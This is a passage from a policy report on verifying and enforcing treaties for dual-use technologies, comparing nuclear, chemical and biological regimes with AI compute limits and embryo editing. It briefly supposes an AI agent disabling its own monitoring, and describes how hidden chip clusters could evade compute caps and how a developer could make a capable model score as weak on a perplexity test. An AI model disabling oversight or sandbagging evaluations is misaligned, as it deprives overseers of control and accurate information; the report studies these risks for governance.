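Nuclear history partly supports the gradual view. Three Mile Island prompted guidelines that experts turned into a treaty only after Chernobyl. Australia's planned rules could have a similar effect if other governments copied them.

Agreed criteria for which AI incidents need a wider response could make people less likely to get used to them. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* so that governments could record the same kinds of information. A severity scale like the IAEA's for nuclear accidents could build on this. Governments might agree to warn other countries within a day of an incident above one level, and to hold an outside investigation or an emergency meeting after one above a higher level. They would then not have to decide what counts as serious during a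 political argument. An American and Chinese hotline for AI incidents, which Ruhl proposed in 2024, would let the two governments pass on such warnings directly.

A severity scale for AI incidents could not rely on damage alone. An incident in which an agent disables its own monitoring may do no harm at the time, yet be stronger evidence of the danger of losing control than a data breach that affects thousands. The first rating may also be wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level four and took a month to raise it to seven, the highest. A scale for AI would need independent experts who could raise a company's first rating as they learned more.

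## Whether limits on dual-use technology can be checked

A duty to report incidents works only if somebody admits to them, so a treaty that limits a technology also needs a way to catch members who lie. Inspectors can do this fairly well for nuclear material, but governments have never agreed on a method for biological weapons.

### Too little information or too many secrets

An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps an enemy. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of a technology determine how hard this is. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast an owner could convert it from one use to the other. The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy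 use the technology. If it is used widely, an inspector checking one weapon will also see a lot that has nothing to do with that weapon.

One difficulty alone need not prevent a treaty. Navies and merchants both relied on ships, but a battleship's guns and armour were easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspectors. Nuclear plants have the opposite problem. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail in what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would also reveal too much about a country's armed forces.

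Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapon technologies, which they counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space weapons since 1970 and biological weapons since 1953. Of these, only biological weapons have a treaty, and it has no means of verification. They rate 23 cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

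The best evidence comes from technologies that changed category, such as long-range missiles, which became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the mid-1960s the United States proposed a freeze on these missiles but also wanted to inspect space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets for missiles and space launches. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets looked different, so Washington stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

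Three rounds of American-Soviet talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might disclose too much. Relations between the superpowers also changed in these years, so the technology is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failure.

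One weakness of the theory is that Vaynman and Volpe chose the categories and judged the results themselves. They also count motor vehicles as strong support without listing any attempt to limit them. They rate both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons as having few military uses and many civilian ones, yet put only the biological weapons in the dead zone. Something besides these two features must explain why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not.

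| Technology | Can an outsider tell banned from permitted use? | How widely is it used? | Source of the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | No | Few military or civilian uses | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Chemicals | No | Few military uses, many civilian | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Pathogens since 1953 | No | Few military uses, many civilian | Vaynman and Volpe |
| AI | Probably not | Soon very widely, in both | Vaynman and Volpe, as a forecast |
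| Embryo editing | Not without records or genetic tests | Fertility clinics; no military use | An extension of their theory |

Embryo editing is outside the study because it is not a weapon, but by the study's two tests it is most like nuclear material. An edited pregnancy looks like any other pregnancy that began in a fertility clinic, so outsiders would need access to the clinic to check. They would see private patient information there, which would have to be kept strictly confidential, but their access would not threaten a country's defences.

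### How nuclear inspectors count

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Plant operators keep accounts of it, much as a bank does of money. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. At the end of each period they work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

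The amount of nuclear material measured at a plant rarely matches its records exactly, because no measurement is perfect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel may handle 8 tonnes a year, so a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore also need cameras, frequent checks and sometimes a permanent presence. The agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, since a state that had prepared in advance could turn it into a weapon in weeks.

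Measurements can expose a false declaration. North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, but samples from its plant showed that it had done so several times. In 1993, the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

Secret nuclear sites are hard to find, as inspectors learned in Iraq. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must also declare its uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors usually get access with 24 hours' notice, and they can collect dust from surfaces. A few particles of it can show that somebody enriched uranium in a room years earlier.

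Inspectors still need to know where to look. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came afterwards (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The IAEA also cannot punish anyone itself and reports to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

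The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, modelled on the IAEA. Ordinary factories use some of the same ingredients as weapon makers, so members must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit some of them. Chemical companies lobbied for limits on these visits to protect their trade secrets.

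A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. The host may cover sensitive equipment or keep inspectors out of particular rooms, but must make a reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires its council's consent for an inspection.

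No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. One likely reason is that an accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the most success with weapons that states declare. By 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. In September 2017, less than six months before the novichok attack in Britain, Russia announced that it had destroyed the last of its declared weapons.

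### Biological weapons, without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. A member that suspects a breach can only consult the other members or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union had helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and was already breaking it. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, as cover for much of its weapons work. The programme, which also included the military's own laboratories, came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a war.

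Western governments suspected the programme existed, especially after the Sverdlovsk leak of 1979, but they learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia never fully opened its military laboratories. Wasil and colleagues argue that the convention failed to detect the programme because it lacked verification and relied on states to report on themselves.

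Routine inspections might not have produced proof either, given what happened in 1991. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium is scarce and has to be made in a large plant. Bacteria multiply, so a state can destroy all but one vial of its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow the rest later. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. But inspectors might well have noticed a programme of this size, and their requests for access would have made it harder to run.

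From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add inspections. The 2001 draft ran to about 200 pages and provided for declarations, visits to declared laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. These objections closely match the two halves of Vaynman and Volpe's theory. The talks collapsed, and members have not agreed on a replacement. Shaw and colleagues expect the lack of inspections to matter more as AI helps people design organisms, because a dangerous capability could appear before anyone can confidently say a weapons programme exists.

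### What inspectors could see of AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that limits on military AI will fail. Any sign of what a system is for would lie deep in its code, and states will not let rivals inspect that code if their armed forces and industries widely use the same technology.

Inspectors would not need to tell a military model from a civilian one if a limit on the size of training runs applied to both, though civilians would then lose some benefits too. Inspections could still expose secrets, because a data centre may hold valuable models and run military work on the same machines. Scher and colleagues accept that their own plan could leak sensitive information.

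Chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so a treaty body could record new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already sold would be harder to track. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chips equal to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of them. A register covering 99% of the world's total would still miss the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s.

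A large data centre is hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellite images can show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A thousand of these chips need only about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory or office complex might use.

After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to learn what its chips are doing. Developers could declare each training run in advance, and inspectors could check the declaration against the machines' records. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would begin by establishing whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They would need continuing physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking, but these still have to be developed.

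Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting what harm an AI model could do. Inspectors can count chips and estimate computing operations, but these measure the danger only indirectly.

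### How long a limit on computation would last

Suppose a group hides 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40% of an H100's peak speed in a number format that developers often use for training. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so in about 29 days they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The group would be using about one in every 16,000 of the world's AI chips, and an inspector who came once a month could miss the entire run.

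Today a run of 10²⁴ operations would not produce a leading model. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take these chips almost eight years, so a group in a hurry would need about 100,000 chips, which is much harder to hide. But the number of operations needed for a given result keeps falling as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need a hundredth as many, or 10²⁴, after about 2.6 years.

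The table shows how many chips a 29-day run would need to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, assuming chips get no faster.

| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold yearly gain | Chips, sixfold yearly gain | Chips, threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 460 | 3,700 |
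| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 77 | 1,200 |

After five years of sixfold gains, 13 chips would be enough. Scher and colleagues' draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

The rate of improvement is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, at which the hundredfold gain would take between 2.6 and 6.6 years. Ho and colleagues also simplify by treating capability as a single number. And a hidden group would have to know the new methods, which leading companies try to keep secret.

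AI progress may also have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own code. The models' average error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The data come from one company and cover one kind of text, and more computation may explain some of the change, but the result is a reason not to assume a steady rate of progress.

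Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that computation is already a poor guide to capability. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so controlling chips would still matter even if a fixed limit on each training run did not.

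On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation (*backslashN's Shortform*). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10²⁶ operations. If dangerous capabilities appear only in the largest runs, inspectors have more time.

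### Lower limits, research controls and capability tests

The simplest response is to lower the limit as efficiency improves. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a US regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June and expects that threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors.

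David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold. The gap appears to be much smaller for most of Anthropic's models, based on Kaplan's figures.

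Sacks's objection gets stronger each time the limit is lowered. To keep pace with sixfold annual gains, a treaty limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall below 5 × 10²¹ within three years. Universities and small companies could exceed that with a few chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor either a large share of the world's computing power from the start or a share that grows over time.

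Another response, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is to restrict research as well as chips. Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips, because an idea leaves little physical trace. Their plan relies partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest measuring how much of its computation a company devotes to research on new capabilities. Each company would log every job its chips perform, and auditors would check the logs. In one of their illustrations, that research falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. They admit that companies could defeat the basic version, but think that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Their method would work for companies that accept auditors, but would not find a secret laboratory.

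Testing what a model can do avoids having to guess its abilities from its size. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken after the first stage of its training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity does not measure what a model learns in later training, when developers teach it to solve problems and write code. A company could also cheat by making a capable model score as a weak one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would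 easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and that capabilities could jump suddenly if someone stole those methods or broke the limit. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research as well.

A capability test only works once a developer has trained a model and handed it over. Chip monitoring therefore remains the main way to find developers who hide their models, and it works best while dangerous models still need large data centres.

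Vaynman and Volpe suggest instead restricting how states use technologies in the dead zone. Other countries can often observe an attack even when they cannot inspect the system behind it. But they can respond only after the damage is done, which does not help people who fear an irreversible disaster.

### Finding an edited pregnancy

A few skilled people could edit embryos in one room, without anything on the scale of a chip factory or a 140-megawatt data centre. Fertility clinics already have the necessary microscopes, incubators and fine glass needles because they routinely inject single sperm into eggs. Laboratories around the world order editing materials for ordinary research, and editing an embryo takes only a microscopic amount.

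Clinics worldwide carry out roughly three million cycles of fertility treatment a year. If 20 of those cycles involved edited embryos, inspectors who checked a random 1% of all cycles and never missed an edit would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one. They would do better to follow up tips and unusual records.

Licensing gives inspectors a place to start. Britain allows only licensed clinics to create or store human embryos outside the body, inspects those clinics, and has kept a national register of treatments since 1991. A clinic that edited embryos would risk losing its licence and its legitimate business. But licensing identifies only the clinics that are allowed to do the work, and an unlicensed clinic would not appear in the register.

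Fertility records can show who treated a couple, how many embryos the clinic created and tested, and which it transferred. An inspector might ask why a couple with no fertility problem needed treatment, or why a clinic had ordered editing materials. But staff can leave things out of the records. He Jiankui's team deceived hospitals with forged approval and substitute blood samples, so an inspector who read only the files might have found nothing wrong.

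A child's DNA is harder to falsify, but it can be ambiguous. Editing tools do not mark the changes they make. Every child is born with dozens of small genetic changes that neither parent has, so one more is weak evidence of editing unless investigators know where to look, in which case the evidence can be very strong. Suppose both parents have two faulty copies of a gene and their child has a normal one. The child could not have inherited it from them, and the chance that a particular letter of DNA changed by itself is less than one in ten million. If a comparison with the parents' DNA ruled out a donor, editing would be the most likely explanation.

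The same edit would be undetectable in a family where one parent has a normal copy of the gene, because the child could have inherited that copy. Imprecise editing is easier to recognise because it may leave unfamiliar deletions at the target or different versions of the gene in different cells. Such evidence will become rarer as methods improve.

A DNA test also cannot show which clinic did the editing or in which country, so prosecutors would still need records or witnesses. A family could refuse a test, and compulsory testing of newborns would invade the privacy of millions of people to find a few edited children. Most evidence would therefore come from staff, patients or doctors who treat the child later, perhaps years after the birth. A ban would deter clinics better if prosecutors could still bring charges that late.

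## Whether treaties work and whether early mistakes can be corrected

Even a treaty with good inspectors can change nothing if its members promised only what they were already doing, or if they don't respond when somebody breaks the rules. Researchers have tried to measure how often treaties change what states do, and most of the results are discouraging.

### What studies of treaties have found

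The widest survey of treaties' effects appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Steven Hoffman and his co-authors searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of them reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

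The original studies measured different outcomes, such as trade, migration and child labour, so the team put the results on a common scale. It converted each one into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Chance alone would rarely produce a Z-statistic above about 2. The team then averaged the Z-statistics for each policy area and checked which treaty features went with higher values.

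In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Membership of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with worse human-rights practices and more child labour, while membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which has no rules on child labour, was associated with less of it. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

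Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to make treaties work better was letting a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific penalty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Germany's unpunished violations of the Versailles Treaty fit this pattern.

Treaties also worked better when few countries negotiated them, perhaps fewer than five. Small groups may be more like-minded, and large ones tend to weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Effects looked larger soon after signing than after ratification or entry into force, which suggests that negotiating changed behaviour more than the legal duty did.

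The team had published its plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, in advance. The plan listed comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries, so the team did not choose them after seeing which ones looked interesting. But it gave "naming and shaming" as an example of enforcement, while Poirier describes a narrower category of formal penalties. The result on enforcement may depend partly on which measures the team counted as enforcement.

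A more serious weakness of the method is that a Z-statistic, which measures how confident researchers can be that an effect exists, rises with the amount of data. All else being equal, an effect measured on 10,000 cases has a Z-statistic ten times as high as the same effect measured on 100. Trade economists can often compare thousands of pairs of countries, while arms control researchers have only a handful of cases. Part of the gap between trade and security treaties may therefore come from the amount of data. The states most willing to accept penalties may also be those that already intend to comply, in which case the penalties would not be the cause of their compliance.

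Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement. The evidence is reason to be cautious about such treaties, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a study can fail to detect an effect that exists.

A treaty's effectiveness depends on who joins as well as on what its text says. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* models what an environmental treaty could achieve if its members fully complied, based on features such as its budget, its enforcement and its members' share of the world economy. On the paper's income-based membership scale from 0 to 1, the Convention on Biological Diversity scores only 0.714, even though almost every country except the United States has joined. If the scale for an AI treaty used computing power instead, an American absence would lower the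 score much further.

### Why arms control is especially hard to judge

Researchers have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than most security agreements and still disagree about its effect. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link.

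The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. Some had no interest in a bomb, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies. In other countries, one government joined sincerely and a later one wanted a bomb but found that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. All these countries look the same in the data, and each has a reason to claim that it never wanted nuclear weapons.

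In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with otherwise very similar non-members. They put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about half of the non-members would start a weapons programme, compared with about 11% of members.

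Fuhrmann and Lupu could not match countries on ambitions their governments kept secret, but according to CSIS, such hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Their result is compatible with the 2022 survey because an average for security treaties can include one that worked and several that did not.

Statistics cannot show whether arms control has prevented a nuclear war between great powers, because no such war has ever happened. A treaty on superintelligence would be even harder to judge. If nobody built a superintelligence and no disaster followed, the treaty might have saved humanity, or there might never have been any danger.

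### Why countries stay outside a useful treaty

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty on sovereign states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

A simple version of the model has 100 identical countries, each deciding whether to cut its pollution. Cutting costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that acts alone therefore loses 7. If all 100 act, each receives 300 in benefits and gains 290 after subtracting the cost.

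Countries in the model first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, while each outsider decides alone. According to lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021), members act only if enough countries have joined for each member's benefit to exceed its cost. If acting costs each member 10, three members would do nothing because each would get only 9, while four would act because each would get 12, a net gain of 2.

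A treaty of four countries is stable. If one left, the other three would stop making cuts, since each would lose 1 by continuing, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fifth country would get 5 if it joined, but it gets 12 by staying out, because it benefits from the four cuts without making any itself. The other 95 stay out for the same reason. The treaty achieves only 4% of what full cooperation would.

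In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) finds that the size of a stable treaty depends on the problem. Three countries can be too many in some cases, while 200 is a small number in others. If each cut in the example gave every country a benefit of only 0.2, a treaty would need 51 members before its members gained by making cuts. Full cooperation would then leave each country only 10 better off instead of 290, so in this example the treaty that attracts more members also offers less to gain.

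Once four countries have joined, every other country is 7 better off outside than inside, so a credible penalty on outsiders of more than 7 makes joining worthwhile for all of them. If they all join, no country is penalized. The penalty is credible only if members are willing to impose it even when doing so hurts their own exporters. The Montreal Protocol penalized outsiders by limiting trade with them, while the Kyoto Protocol had nothing strong enough to bring in the United States or keep Canada.

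Rivalry over AI differs from Barrett's example in ways that make a treaty harder. In the example, an outsider benefits from other countries' cuts but does them no new harm. A country that kept building frontier AI while others stopped might gain a military or commercial lead, so the members could end up worse off than with no treaty. A penalty would have to outweigh that lead. Each country's cuts in the example also add to the total benefit, whereas a single outsider that built a dangerous superintelligence could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

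However, the countries in Barrett's model are identical, whereas two countries lead in frontier AI. A treaty between the United States and China would cover far more than 2% of the problem, and small negotiations like this seem to work best. A leader who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would also have no reason to build it, whatever rivals did. Much of the temptation to stay outside a treaty therefore depends on doubt about the danger.

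Heritable editing has less of a free-rider problem, because a national ban mainly protects children born in that country. If a country in the example gave up 10 to act and kept a benefit of 12, it would act without a treaty. This may help explain why 75 countries already prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. Countries are tempted to become havens, however, because each new ban elsewhere sends more patients to those that still allow the practice. A treaty would have to make treating these patients unprofitable.

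### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Countries might cooperate more if crossing a certain threshold would be disastrous for all of them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, divided into groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15. Each student also had a separate €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall.

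The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. Then they bought their chips. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game. Some groups knew the exact number, while others knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked their number at the end. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
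|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With slightly more uncertainty, cooperation collapsed. In the 100–200 version, one group lowered its risk by 7%, and the other nine did not lower theirs.

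The collapse follows from each player's incentives. A player deciding whether to buy the group's last €1 chip saves 95 cents by skipping it, because the chip would have paid back 5 cents. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, being one chip short adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing €15. That makes the expected loss €1.50, so the player does better to buy the chip. In a range 20 chips wide, the added risk is 5 points and the expected loss is 75 cents, so the player does better to skip it. Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that the saving equals the expected loss at a width of 15.8 chips. In wider ranges, each extra chip would still benefit the group as a whole, but not the player who paid for it.

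In their earlier research, uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. If that holds for AI, disagreement about how bad a disaster would be matters less to cooperation than disagreement about where the danger begins.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that players cooperate more when they know a danger point exists, even if they don't know where, than when there is none. But they may still not cooperate enough to avoid crossing it.

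Better science could narrow the range, though perhaps too late. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* with 750 people recruited online, who played in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could give up to four in each of ten rounds. If the group fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Each version of the game was played by 25 groups.

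When players knew the threshold was 100 tokens, every group reached it. When it was 150, which would take three-quarters of the group's money, only 64% of groups did. Certainty about a danger may therefore not be enough if avoiding it is expensive.

Other groups started with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they received a surprise warning that it was higher than expected. Those who learned that it lay between 145 and 155 gave much more in the second half, but only 36% of these groups reached 150. Among groups given a less precise range of 135 to 165, 28% reached 150, which was no better than the groups that had known only of a range from 100 to 200 from the start.

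Lost time was part of the problem, because a group that had given 60 tokens by halfway needed another 90 and the rules allowed it to give only 100 more. The warning still had some value. Every group that received the precise warning gave at least 100 tokens, compared with 80% of groups that received no warning.

If governments behave like these players, fear of disaster alone will not make them comply with an early AI treaty. The proposed thresholds for regulating AI training differ by a factor of up to ten thousand, so nobody could claim to know the danger point within a narrow range. States therefore need another reason to comply, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties such as trade restrictions. A treaty can also replace the unknown danger point with a known limit, so that a government exceeding it would face a fairly predictable penalty as well as an uncertain disaster.

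Experiments with small sums of money and anonymous partners are a weak guide to diplomacy, where governments deal with one another for decades and can retaliate. In the games, safety also depends on the total of everyone's contributions. With AI, however, a single company might cross the danger point alone, which makes universal restraint more important and harder to achieve. Heritable editing has no such common danger point, so the experiments have little bearing on it.

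### Four ways to correct an early treaty

States that bind themselves before they understand a technology will get some things wrong. They can plan for this with a fixed term, regular review conferences, limits that members can adjust, or a right to withdraw. The table compares the terms of several treaties.

| Agreement | Length | Notice to withdraw | Has anyone left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a member gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended it for everyone |
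| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | No |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | No |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | No |
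| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | The United States, twice |

A fixed term forces governments to reconsider a treaty, but it also gives them a date to prepare for. Companies that expect a limit to expire can stockpile chips and research to use once it does. A treaty can also expire with no replacement, as New START did when relations between the United States and Russia were too poor for them to agree on one.

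Review conferences let members discuss new science without risking the treaty itself, but they usually work by consensus, which is a weakness. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, meet every year to update their lists. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking those updates. New START had a joint commission for settling disputes, but as of January 2023, Russia had not met with it since October 2021.

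Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater see a wider pattern of "institutional paralysis" in environmental treaties, which produce many meetings and decisions but little practical effect. They published their argument, described in Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, after talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025. A review clause is therefore a poor safeguard if one member can block every change.

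Adjustable limits work better when a majority can change them, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can for chemicals it already covers. Great powers may refuse to let others outvote them on AI, but they might accept a narrower arrangement, such as letting a technical body lower a computing limit by a set amount each year unless the members objected.

A right to withdraw makes states more willing to join a treaty, because they can leave if joining turns out to be a mistake. Arms control treaties usually allow withdrawal only after "extraordinary events", as the 1963 test ban does, but the state that wants to leave decides whether such events have occurred. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation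 Treaty in 1993, suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many members of the treaty still do not recognise that withdrawal.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stricter withdrawal clause. A member must give twelve months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it remains bound until the conflict ends. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so nobody knows whether a great power would respect such a clause.

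### When to relax a limit on AI

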